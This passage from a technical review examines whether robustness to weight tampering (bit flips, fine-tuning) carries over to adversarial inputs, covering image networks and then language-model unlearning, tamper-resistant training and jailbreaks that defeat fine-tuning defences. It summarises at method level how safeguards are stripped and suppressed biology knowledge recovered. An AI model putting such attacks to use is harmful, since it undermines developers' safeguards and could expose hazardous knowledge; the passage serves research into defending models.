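4. Keep the flips in the layer where the score fell most.
5. Repeat until the score has fallen far enough or clean accuracy has dropped more than the attacker allows.

Ghavami and colleagues simulated the attack on four small 8-bit networks that they had trained with TRADES, a form of adversarial training that uses both clean and attacked images.

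| Network and data | Clean accuracy before → after | Score without TRADES | Score with TRADES | Score after the flips | Flips |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LeNet-3, MNIST | 99.12% → 98.44% | 0.154 | 0.591 | 0.237 | 30 |
| FCN-2, MNIST | 89.35% → 88.95% | 0.081 | 0.716 | 0.194 | 49 |
| LeNet-5, CIFAR-10 | 79.83% → 78.9% | 0.163 | 0.504 | 0.201 | 71 |
| AlexNet, CIFAR-10 | 72.63% → 72.0% | 0.096 | 0.683 | 0.196 | 101 |

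The bit flips lowered clean accuracy by less than one percentage point in every case, but they lowered the robustness score by 60% to 73%. They removed 81% to 89% of the gain in that score from adversarial training, measured against the networks without TRADES.

The score isn't robust accuracy, however, and it is hard to say what it measures. Ghavami and colleagues define it as the average over images of

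(probability of the top class − probability of the second class) / ‖x‖

where ‖x‖ is the straight-line length of the image. They intend this as a stand-in for the smallest change that would fool the network. But a network can lose confidence without changing any of its labels, and this alone would lower the score, so it could account for some of the reported drop. The numbers don't fit the formula either. A typical MNIST digit has a length of about 9 when pixels run from 0 to 1, so no network could score much above 0.1, yet the table contains scores as high as 0.716. The researchers must have calculated or scaled the score differently.

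They also show examples made with DeepFool, an attack that looks for the smallest change that fools a network. After the flips, the LeNet-3 mislabels altered digits that it had labelled correctly before, and fooling the LeNet-5 takes visibly smaller changes. So the flips seem to weaken the defence on at least some images. Measuring how much would require running PGD at a fixed budget on the same network before and after the flips, preferably one larger than these.

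Protecting the weights against this attack can indirectly help defend against adversarial inputs. A checksum doesn't make a network more robust, but on an adversarially trained network it could detect these flips and restore the original weights, preserving the robustness gained from training. An owner who checks for tampering only by measuring clean accuracy would probably miss the attack.

### What He and colleagues tested

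None of these experiments shows whether adversarial training makes ordinary bit-flip attacks harder. Wang and colleagues, who developed Aegis, say that adversarial training doesn't stop these attacks, and cite the 2020 paper by He and colleagues. In 2020, Stutz and colleagues described the same paper differently, as an argument that training on adversarially chosen bit errors doesn't improve robustness.

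Adversarial training changes the images and training on bit errors changes the weights, so a failure of one is not evidence that the other would fail.

The paper by He and colleagues fits Stutz and colleagues' description better. Its abstract covers only attacks on weights and names two defences, binarisation-aware training and piecewise clustering. The paper's code, published by elliothe, lists the same two under training-based defences and has no option for training on adversarial images. The method that failed was therefore most likely training on flipped bits, and the paper is weak support for a claim about adversarial training in the usual sense.

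If that is right, the negative result is more relevant to Aegis than Wang and colleagues' citation suggests. Aegis's robustness training, ROB, also uses flipped bits, although it trains only the internal classifiers. It gave at least some protection against ProFlip.

Stutz and colleagues report a contrary result for whole networks. Training on chosen flips left test error about 8 points lower than training on random flips did. Part of the disagreement may come from how the two groups measured success. He and colleagues counted the flips needed to push accuracy below 11%, whereas Stutz and colleagues fixed the number of flips and measured the remaining error. A defence could improve accuracy under a moderate attack without much changing the number of flips needed to push it below 11%. Stutz and colleagues also clipped the weights, which may have helped the network learn to tolerate flips.

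The question about adversarial training would be fairly easy to answer. An experimenter could train several ordinary and several adversarially trained networks of the same design, convert them all to 8 bits, and run progressive bit search on each with a fixed number of flips. The experimenter would need to measure both clean accuracy and accuracy under PGD after each flip, since Ghavami and colleagues' attack suggests that accuracy under PGD can fall well before clean accuracy does. The experimenter would also need to measure the ratio of each layer's largest weight to its typical weight. If adversarially trained networks broke after fewer flips and had larger outliers, that would support a version of Fasfous and colleagues' explanation. If they did so without larger outliers, something else would have to be the cause, perhaps their lower confidence.

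## Changing inputs and weights at the same time

An attacker might slightly alter both an image and the weights, and testing the two attacks separately would miss their combined effect. In *Non-Singular Adversarial Robustness of Neural Networks*, Tsai, Hsu and colleagues (2021) attacked the same small networks both ways at once and derived a limit on the combined damage. This limit extends the earlier comparison of shifts in a single unit to a whole network, and suggests when one defence should help against both attacks.

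### A limit on the combined damage

This example uses a network with four layers of weights, W¹ to W⁴, ReLU activations and no bias terms. The attacker can change every pixel by up to ε_x and every second-layer weight by up to ε_w. To change the predicted label, the attacker must eliminate the correct class's lead over another class, measured as the difference between their logits.

Write ‖W‖ for a layer's largest row total: for each unit, add up the sizes of its incoming weights, ignoring their signs, and take the largest total in the layer. The errors then grow as follows:

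1. The altered image shifts each first-layer sum by at most ε_x · ‖W¹‖. A ReLU never enlarges a difference, so the units' outputs shift by no more than that.
2. The altered weights shift each second-layer sum by at most ε_w · Z, where Z is the total of the first-layer outputs on the clean image.
3. The shifted first-layer outputs also pass through the altered weights. If each second-layer unit has n incoming weights, this adds at most ε_x · ‖W¹‖ · (‖W²‖ + n · ε_w).
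4. The third layer multiplies the error by at most ‖W³‖. The last layer multiplies it by at most D, the total difference between the weights leading to the two classes.

Putting these together gives

largest fall in the lead = D · ‖W³‖ · [ ε_w · Z + ε_x · ‖W¹‖ · (‖W²‖ + n · ε_w) ]

Suppose the first layer has 20 units like the one in the earlier illustrations, each taking its own 100 pixels as input with weights of 0.06. On a mid-grey image each unit outputs 3, so Z is 60. Let ‖W²‖ be 2, ‖W³‖ 1.5 and D 2, with ε_w = 0.01 and ε_x = 8/255. The weight change contributes 0.01 × 60 = 0.60 and the image change 0.19 × 2.2 = 0.41. Multiplying their sum by 3 gives 3.0. If the correct class leads by more than 3.0, no allowed combination of changes can alter the label. The label may still be safe with a smaller lead, because the calculation assumes that every error is in the worst direction at every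 layer.

### When one penalty should help against both

The weights of the third and fourth layers multiply both kinds of error, so shrinking them should help against both attacks. Shrinking the first layer's weights should also help against both, since it lowers ‖W¹‖ and Z. But ‖W²‖ appears only in the image part, so penalizing it doesn't reduce the effect of errors in the second layer's weights.

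However, a penalty that shrinks the weights helps only if training also keeps the correct class's lead large. Halving every weight in the third layer lowers the limit from 3.0 to 1.5, but it also halves every logit. This halves the correct class's lead, so the network is exactly as easy to fool as before.

Tsai and colleagues therefore added the penalties to the ordinary classification loss:

loss + α · (image part of the limit) + β · (weight part of the limit)

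This version of the limit allows changes in all layers. For each image it uses the rival class that makes the penalty largest.

### The MNIST experiment

They trained networks with dense layers of 128, 64, 32 and 10 units on MNIST digits. Then they ran 100 steps of a joint PGD attack, which moves the pixels and the weights along the signs of their gradients and clips each to its own budget. Repeating this for many pairs of budgets gave a map of accuracy for each network, which they summarised as an area under the curve. The workshop version of *Non-Singular Adversarial Robustness of Neural Networks* (2021) gives the areas:

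| Training | Settings | Area |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | No penalties | 12.18 |
| "Weight perturbation" | α = β = 0.25, ε_w = 0.01, ε_x = 0.01 | 15.07 |
| Adversarial | ε_x = 0.09 | 20.37 |
| Adversarial, weak weight penalty | ε_x = 0.08, β = 0.0003 | 21.51 |
| Adversarial, strong weight penalty | ε_x = 0.03, β = 0.005 | 25.23 |
| Both penalties, no adversarial training | α = β = 0.02, ε_w = 0.02, ε_x = 0.3 | 17.74 |

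Protection hardly carried over in either direction. The adversarially trained network was less robust than the ordinary one when only the weights changed, and the "weight perturbation" network was only slightly better than the ordinary one when only the image changed. That slight gain is poor evidence of carry-over because, if the published settings are right, this network's loss also included the image penalty, which gave it some protection against altered images.

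Tsai and colleagues tested three jointly protected networks. The two that combined adversarial training with a weight penalty did significantly better than the networks without joint protection. The third, which had both penalties but no adversarial training, scored 13% below plain adversarial training, although Tsai and colleagues say that all three did significantly better.

The best network scored 24% higher than the one with plain adversarial training, but it also trained on much smaller image changes (0.03 instead of 0.09), so the penalty may not explain the whole gain. The network with the weak penalty trained on image changes of almost the same size as the plain one, and its area was only 6% larger. The paper reports no repeated training runs, so that 6% gain could be due to chance.

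The area can also mislead. Adversarial training raised it by 67% over ordinary training even though it made the network more fragile to weight changes, because the gain in robustness to input changes outweighed that loss. The two edges of the map, where only one budget is above zero, are a better place to look for carry-over.

### How far this applies to bit flips

The networks have about 111,000 weights, and the attack moves each by at most 0.05 in 100 steps. A bit-flip attack changes a few weights by much more. In the example above, if the second layer's quantisation step is 0.005, flipping one weight's top bit changes it by 0.64 and shifts one unit's sum by 0.64 × 3 = 1.92. That is over three times the 0.60 shift that the small changes to all the weights can cause, although it affects only one unit in the layer.

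The weight penalty may not protect well against bit flips either. It lowers the total of the activations, but the damage from a flip depends on the single activation that the flipped weight multiplies. A network could lower the total by making most activations close to zero and keeping a few large, and the weights that multiply those few would then be good targets.

A fixed weight budget can also make a network with larger weights seem more tolerant of changes to them. Doubling every weight in the four-layer network multiplies the correct class's lead by 16, but multiplies the damage from a fixed change to the second-layer weights by only 8. The network then seems twice as tolerant of altered weights, even though doubling them doesn't change the label it gives any image, adversarial or not. Differences in overall weight size could therefore account for part of the gap between the ordinary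 and adversarially trained networks.

Dangarikar and Merkel also mapped accuracy over weight faults and input changes together, again on MNIST.

### A joint attack on larger networks

*Relating Adversarially Robust Generalization to Flat Minima*, by Stutz, Hein and Schiele, avoids the scale problem by limiting the change in each layer's weights to a fraction of their norm. They adversarially trained ResNet-18 networks on CIFAR-10 in many ways, then measured how much the loss on adversarial images rose when the weights also changed, either at random (by up to 50%) or in the most harmful direction (by up to 0.075%). They searched for the most harmful direction by running PGD on the images and weights jointly.

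| Added to adversarial training | Robust accuracy at 8/255 | Loss increase, random changes | Loss increase, chosen changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 37.2% | 1.21 | 6.48 |
| Adversarial weight perturbation | 45.7% | 0.35 | 2.68 |
| Weight clipping | 43.5% | 0.41 | 4.57 |
| Random errors in the training labels | 43.8% | 0.33 | 0.93 |
| AutoAugment (automatic data augmentation) | 46.0% | 0.49 | 0.69 |

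Across all the networks tested, those with a lower loss on adversarial images also tended to have a smaller increase in loss when the weights changed. The correlation was 0.85 for random changes but only 0.54 for deliberately chosen ones, which are closer to what an attacker does. As with other measures of flatness, some of the correlation may come from confidence, because making a network less confident in its wrong answers lowers both the loss and its increase without correcting any of those answers.

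AutoAugment gave the smallest increase under chosen weight changes, even though it only alters the training images. Adversarial weight perturbation, which trains the network with altered weights, did worse on this measure. So a method can make a network more tolerant of small weight changes without introducing such changes during training.

These results don't conflict with the finding that adversarial training makes networks more fragile to faulty weights. Stutz and colleagues compared adversarially trained networks with one another, not with an ordinary network. Their chosen weight changes were also much smaller than a bit flip. In a layer of 10,000 equally large weights, flipping the top bit of one weight changes the layer by about 1% of its length, 13 times the largest change they allowed.

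### Is min-max training on weights meaningful?

Tsai and colleagues used penalties because they considered adversarial training on weights "not meaningful", since the minimisation and the maximisation would both act on the same weights. Their companion paper, *Formalizing Generalization and Adversarial Robustness of Neural Networks to Weight Perturbations* (2021), describes such training more mildly as "not straightforward".

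The milder version is easier to defend. For any set of weights, the worst loss within a given distance is a single number, which training can try to reduce. AdvBET did this with chosen bit flips and reduced the test error under attack, so the procedure can work. SAM makes small changes to every weight, and *Incorruptible Neural Networks* (2026) applies it to the much larger weight errors of analog chips.

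SAM also trains on altered weights alone, and it helps against adversarial images too. *On the Duality Between Sharpness-Aware Minimization and Adversarial Training* reports that SAM raised accuracy on CIFAR-100 under AutoAttack from 11.4% to 25.4%, with a very small L2 budget of 32/255. Clean accuracy rose from 76.5% to 78.7%. The paper's opening comparison starts from 3.4%, but that network was trained with the Adam optimiser, which did worse than plain gradient descent.

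The benefit was also smaller for other network designs. On CIFAR-10, SAM added 11.9 points of robust accuracy to a ResNet-18, but only 2.4 to a wider ResNet and 2.9 to a vision transformer (a design that processes an image as a sequence of patches).

*Improving robustness to corruptions with multiplicative weight perturbations* (2024) uses the link between weights and inputs to protect against ordinary image corruptions rather than adversarial changes. Multiplying a first-layer weight by 1.1 has the same effect on a unit's sum as multiplying the pixel it applies to by 1.1. Randomly multiplying the weights during training can therefore stand in for training on corrupted images.

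### What joint training costs

Adversarial weight perturbation is the best-known method that trains on altered images and altered weights together. The 2024 comparison with SAM measured its cost in clean accuracy on a CIFAR-10 ResNet-18, again with AutoAttack at 32/255:

| Training | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 94.5% | 31.7% |
| SAM, strongest setting in this comparison | 94.7% | 51.8% |
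| Adversarial, L∞ | 84.5% | 79.5% |
| Adversarial, L∞, with altered weights | 82.0% | 80.1% |
| Adversarial, L2 | 89.2% | 84.8% |
| Adversarial, L2, with altered weights | 89.7% | 86.3% |

Most of the loss in clean accuracy comes from altering the images. L∞ adversarial training lowered clean accuracy by 10 points, and altering the weights as well lowered it by another 2.5 while raising robustness by 0.6 points. The paper suggests that altering images and weights together makes learning much harder, but with L2 training, altering the weights as well didn't lower clean accuracy any further.

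Testing with small input changes may understate the benefit, since the networks trained on larger ones. At the usual 8/255, Stutz, Hein and Schiele found a gain of 8.5 points from adversarial weight perturbation (see their table above). But when they stopped each training run at its best point, the gain was only 1.0 point (45.4% to 46.4%). With 1,000 test images, a difference that small could be chance. Altering the weights seems to help mainly by preventing overfitting, in which robustness to new images falls late in training.

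The comparison with SAM has no results for joint training on networks larger than the ResNet-18. L∞ adversarial training alone lowered clean accuracy by 8.0 points on the wider ResNet and 7.0 points on the vision transformer, so joint training would probably lower it by at least several points on both.

Other researchers have tried to make the weight changes less disruptive or reduce the computation they require. *Adversarial Training* (2024), a survey, describes a method by Park and colleagues that alters only certain sensitive layers, to limit the effect on the network's predictions. *Time-Efficient Evaluation and Enhancement of Adversarial Robustness in Deep Neural Networks* sets a separate limit on the weight changes in each layer and computes the image and weight changes at the same time, both from the original weights. This relies on the weight changes being small enough that the altered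 image still fools the altered network. Changes the size of a bit flip could easily be too large.

### Joint attacks with real bit flips

Attackers can also choose the bit flips and the image change together. *Versatile Weight Attack via Flipping Limited Bits* treats every stored bit as a variable that must be 0 or 1, and solves for the bits and the trigger in a single optimisation. *Hardly Perceptible Trojan Attack against Neural Networks with Bit Flips* (2022) does something similar with a trigger made of faint noise and slight warping. For the most vulnerable target class, six bit flips gave a 98.7% success rate.

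The same paper compared three versions of the attack: using the trigger alone, choosing the trigger first and the flips afterwards, and choosing both together. The trigger alone had a relatively low success rate, and choosing both together worked best in every case.

In the four-layer example, the two changes can reinforce each other. Suppose the attacker flips the top bits of six weights leading into one second-layer unit, raising three of them by 0.64 and lowering the other three by 0.64. On a clean mid-grey image, all six weights multiply an activation of 3, so the unit's sum stays the same. The attacker then alters the image to raise the three activations with raised weights by 0.19 and lower the other three by 0.19. This shifts the sum by an extra 6 × 0.64 × 0.19 ≈ 0.7, about twice the 0.38 that the image change could produce with the original weights. The owner would see nothing wrong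 on the clean image, and testing the undamaged network on adversarial images would miss most of the effect.

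## Language models: changed weights and adversarial prompts

An attacker can change a language model's weights by flipping bits or by fine-tuning, which means training the model further on new text. Anyone can fine-tune an open-weight model, whose weights the developer has published, and some developers let customers fine-tune a private model through an online service. An attacker can also manipulate the input by using an adversarial prompt, or jailbreak, which is text that makes the model do something its developers trained it not to do.

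Prompts have no counterpart to ε, because the attacker can usually write anything and words can't change by a small amount the way pixels can. The earlier arithmetic about small input changes applies only loosely to them. The argument about networks that compute the same function still holds, since it covers any input, including text.

### Rotated Robustness

One flipped bit can ruin a language model with billions of weights. Liu and Chen (2026), in *Rotated Robustness*, flipped the top bit of one weight in an 8-bit version of Qwen2.5-7B, and its perplexity rose from 6.13 to about 428,000. (Perplexity measures how poorly a model predicts text. At a perplexity of 6, the model is about as uncertain as if it were choosing among six equally likely words.)

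The flipped weight multiplies an unusually large activation, and flips do the most damage where activations are largest. Language models often have a few outlier channels, positions in a layer's input where the values are far larger than elsewhere. The channel this weight multiplies peaked at 141, the highest of the layer's 3,584 channels.

Rotated Robustness spreads the outliers over many channels. For a layer with input x and weights W, it uses the identity

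xW = (xQ)(QᵀW)

where Q is an orthogonal matrix, which means that QQᵀ leaves everything unchanged. The basic operation mixes two channels:

(a, b) → ((a + b)/√2, (a − b)/√2)

For example, activations of (6, 0) and weights of (0.1, 0.3) give a weighted sum of 0.6. Mixing changes the activations to (4.24, 4.24) and the weights to (0.283, −0.141), but the sum is still 0.6. Before mixing, an error of 0.5 in the first weight would shift the sum by 3.0, and the same error in the second would not change it. After mixing, an error of 0.5 in either weight would shift the sum by 2.1.

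Mixing for k rounds spreads one channel's value over 2ᵏ channels and shrinks it by a factor of 2^(k/2) in each. Liu and Chen measure every channel's peak on sample text and apply the most rounds to the channels with the highest peaks. They rotate the weights once, in advance, and the activations each time the model runs. In the Qwen example, mixing spreads the outlier over 2,048 channels, so it contributes about 3.1 to each instead of 141 to one.

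They ran progressive bit search on eight language models, with up to 100 flips, and counted a perplexity above 100 as a collapse. The unprotected models collapsed after 2 to 18 flips. With the rotation, one collapsed after 79 flips and another after 99, and the other six survived all 100. With QuaRot, a rotation that other researchers designed to improve quantisation, five of the eight models survived all 100 flips.

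These tests allow flips only in the weights of the model's linear layers. They exclude the quantisation scales, where one error affects a whole group of weights, and the rotation's stored settings. Liu and Chen also calculate that reproducing the single-bit Qwen fault in the rotated model would take 6,133 bit changes. That figure applies only to this fault, and they caution that a different attack could need fewer changes.

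### Does the rotation affect adversarial prompts?

In exact arithmetic, the rotated model responds to every prompt just as the original does, because the identity holds for every x. The defence therefore can't make the model more or less robust to adversarial prompts. The rotation changes only the effect of errors in the stored weights, much like the rescaling that Stock and colleagues studied.

In practice the match is approximate, because Liu and Chen round the rotated weights to 8 bits. The unprotected model is also rounded from the same original, so the comparison is between two slightly different roundings. The difference seems small. Llama-2-7B had a perplexity of 5.18 without the defence and 5.20 with it, even after 30 hostile flips. The figures for Qwen2.5-7B were 6.13 and 6.25.

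A prompt that barely works on one version of the model might fail on the other. But there is no reason to expect the rounding to help the defender more than the attacker, and an attacker who searched for new prompts on the rotated model would probably do about as well. Liu and Chen tested only ordinary text and multiple-choice questions, not adversarial prompts.

No other bit-flip defence for language models appears to have been tested on adversarial prompts either. Liu and Chen compare their defence with two others, RADAR and FaR. RADAR only checks the weights, so it doesn't need such a test. FaR rewires connections inside the model to spread importance more evenly among them, which can change the model's answers, so its effect on adversarial prompts is an open question.

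There are even fewer defences against targeted flips. *Targeted Bit-Flip Attacks on LLM-Based Agents* (2026) finds none designed for agents, which are language models that use software tools. It tests an idealised defence that makes up to 100 of the most critical bits impossible to flip, but the attack still succeeds more than 90% of the time.

### Tampering and prompts compared on 65 models

There is much more evidence on fine-tuning. In *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities*, Che, Casper and colleagues (2025) studied unlearning, which is training meant to remove particular knowledge from a model. They used eight methods to try to remove hazardous biology knowledge from Llama-3-8B-Instruct, an open-weight model from Meta. They saved eight versions from each training run and added one published model, for a total of 65.

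They attacked each model in eleven ways and measured how much its accuracy rose on a multiple-choice biology test. Five attacks changed only the prompt. The other six tampered with the model: two altered its internal activations, one removed some of its weights, and three fine-tuned it on either harmless text or biology papers.

The table shows the best version from four of the eight methods. Guessing would score 25%.

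| Unlearning method | No attack | Best prompt attack | Best tampering attack | Conversation score (0 to 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 70% | 75% | 71% | 0.78 |
| RMU: disrupts activations on the topic | 26% | 34% | 57% | 0.68 |
| ELM: imitates a model without the knowledge | 24% | 38% | 71% | 0.76 |
| Representation rerouting: redirects activations on the topic | 26% | 28% | 66% | 0.76 |
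| TAR: trains against simulated fine-tuning | 28% | 29% | 36% | 0.12 |

Resistance to prompts did not reliably predict resistance to tampering. Prompts raised the rerouted model's accuracy by only two points, but tampering raised it by 40. Three of the methods left out of the table had similar results, with gains of one or two points from prompts and 33 to 42 from tampering. TAR resisted both kinds of attack, but the model trained with it often had trouble writing fluently, which is reflected in its low conversation score.

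In the other direction, Che and colleagues report that tampering helps to predict the success of unseen prompt attacks. This result has two parts, which come from different kinds of tampering:

- **Correlation.** Models that were more vulnerable to the milder kinds of tampering (altered activations, removed weights, fine-tuning on harmless text) also tended to be more vulnerable to prompts.
- **A cautious estimate.** The better of two fine-tuning attacks on biology text recovered at least as much knowledge as the best prompt attack on 64 of the 65 models. Against a private prompt attack from the UK AI Security Institute, the figure was 60 of 65.

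The prompt attacks correlated strongly with one another, at 0.78 to 0.97. Correlations between tampering and prompt attacks varied more and were generally weaker. Che and colleagues used four attacks to predict how well the most successful prompt attack would work on a model. The correlation between prediction and result was 0.77 when all four were prompt attacks and 0.83 when the four included tampering. Including tampering didn't improve predictions of average success across the prompt attacks.

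The 65 models are also not fully independent, since 64 of them come from eight training runs. Che and colleagues acknowledge this and don't treat their p-values as formal tests. They repeated the comparison on nine separately published models, most of them trained to refuse harmful requests, and found no clear correlation between the success of tampering and the success of single prompts. Fine-tuning still matched or beat the best of the five prompt attacks on eight of the nine models.

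### Why the correlation isn't carry-over

In the image experiments, researchers hardened a network against one attack and tested it against the other. Che and colleagues instead compared many models, so a third factor could easily make both kinds of robustness rise together. Suppose unlearning erased most of the knowledge in one model but only hid it in another. Prompts and fine-tuning will both recover more from the second model. The two vulnerabilities then correlate, even though making the second model harder to fine-tune might do nothing to stop prompts from reaching the hidden knowledge.

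Erasing forbidden knowledge from a language model has no obvious equivalent for an image classifier. Adversarial images exploit the network's sensitivity to small changes, which a defender can't remove by erasing particular knowledge.

The attacks also differ from those in the image experiments. Each of Che and colleagues' prompt attacks had to work on many questions at once, which makes it more like a weight attack than an adversarial image. Their tampering attacks have little in common with bit flips, because fine-tuning makes many small, coordinated changes and none of the six flips a few chosen bits.

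*Powering up AI Capability Evaluations with Model Tampering Attacks* (Casper, 2025) argues that resistance to fine-tuning could help show that a model is safe, even when its weights stay private. If fine-tuning nearly always recovers at least as much suppressed knowledge as prompts do, a model that withstands fine-tuning should also withstand prompts. This inference is reasonable for models not trained specifically to resist fine-tuning. A model with that training can pass the fine-tuning test and still have the knowledge, much as networks trained on FGSM images passed FGSM tests but failed under PGD.

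### Training against fine-tuning

Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues (2024), in *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, introduced TAR (tampering attack resistance), which is adversarial training with fine-tuning as the attack:

1. Start with a model that already has an ordinary safeguard, such as unlearning.
2. Fine-tune a copy of it, as an attacker would.
3. Measure how much of the safeguard the copy has lost, and compute the gradient of that loss at the copy's weights.
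4. Apply the gradient to the original model, together with a second gradient that preserves its ordinary abilities.
5. Repeat with other simulated attacks.

The training solves

minimise over θ: λ₁ · average of [ safeguard loss at attack(θ) ] + λ₂ · loss of ordinary ability at θ

where attack(θ) is the fine-tuned copy. Stutz and colleagues' training on chosen bit flips has the same form, with flips in place of fine-tuning.

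Across up to 26 kinds of fine-tuning attack, the TAR model averaged 35.2% on the biology test, compared with 64.9% for RMU. TAR's chemistry and cybersecurity scores were closer to guessing, at 27.1% and 28.6%. TAR also lowered accuracy on unrelated subjects by an average of 10.6 points. It protected less reliably against some kinds of fine-tuning that differed from those used in training.

Tamirisa and colleagues put adversarial prompts outside their threat model and didn't train for them. They did use jailbreak prompts to test a second version of TAR, which protects a model's refusals. Their main comparison gives results only after fine-tuning, so it tests both attacks together. In that comparison, the prompts succeeded 63.9% of the time on the TAR model and 72.5% on the ordinary Llama-3-8B-Instruct.

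The same comparison gives some evidence on whether protection against adversarial prompts carries over to changes in the weights. Representation rerouting, when applied to refusals, is a defence against jailbreaks, and the rerouted Llama model resisted the prompts before fine-tuning. After fine-tuning, the prompts succeeded 84.8% of the time, 12 points more than on the ordinary model. With R2D2, which trains a model directly on adversarial prompts, the final success rate was 78.3%, but this comparison is weaker because R2D2 was built on a different model. Hardening against prompts did not make either model's refusals harder to remove by fine-tuning.

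### Jailbreaking models that resist fine-tuning

Kuo, Smith and Yadav (2026) most directly tested whether protection against changed weights also protects against adversarial prompts. In *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses are Susceptible to Simple Attacks*, they tried well-known jailbreaking strategies that involve no fine-tuning on models with safeguards meant to withstand harmful fine-tuning. On three benchmarks of harmful requests, the jailbreaks raised the attack success rate from below 10% to between 16% and 96%.

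This is a problem for Casper's argument, because developers had designed the safeguards to resist fine-tuning and simpler attacks still succeeded. It doesn't contradict TAR's good result against prompts in Che and colleagues' tests, because that model had lost much of its general ability along with its knowledge of biology, so there may have been little left for a prompt to recover.

The wide range of success rates is consistent with some carry-over. A success rate of 16% could mean that a safeguard stopped most jailbreaks, or that the attack was weak against that model even without the safeguard. To distinguish these explanations, an experimenter would need to run the same attacks on the model from before the safeguard was added, and search for new prompts on each version.

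*TamperBench* (2026) could make such comparisons easier. It is an open-source toolkit that tests 21 open-weight models, with and without added defences, against nine tampering attacks. Attacking each defended model and its undefended parent with adversarial prompts, before any tampering, would directly measure how much the defences also protect against those prompts. The defended models would also have to remain fluent, since a model that can barely answer questions will resist almost any adversarial prompt.
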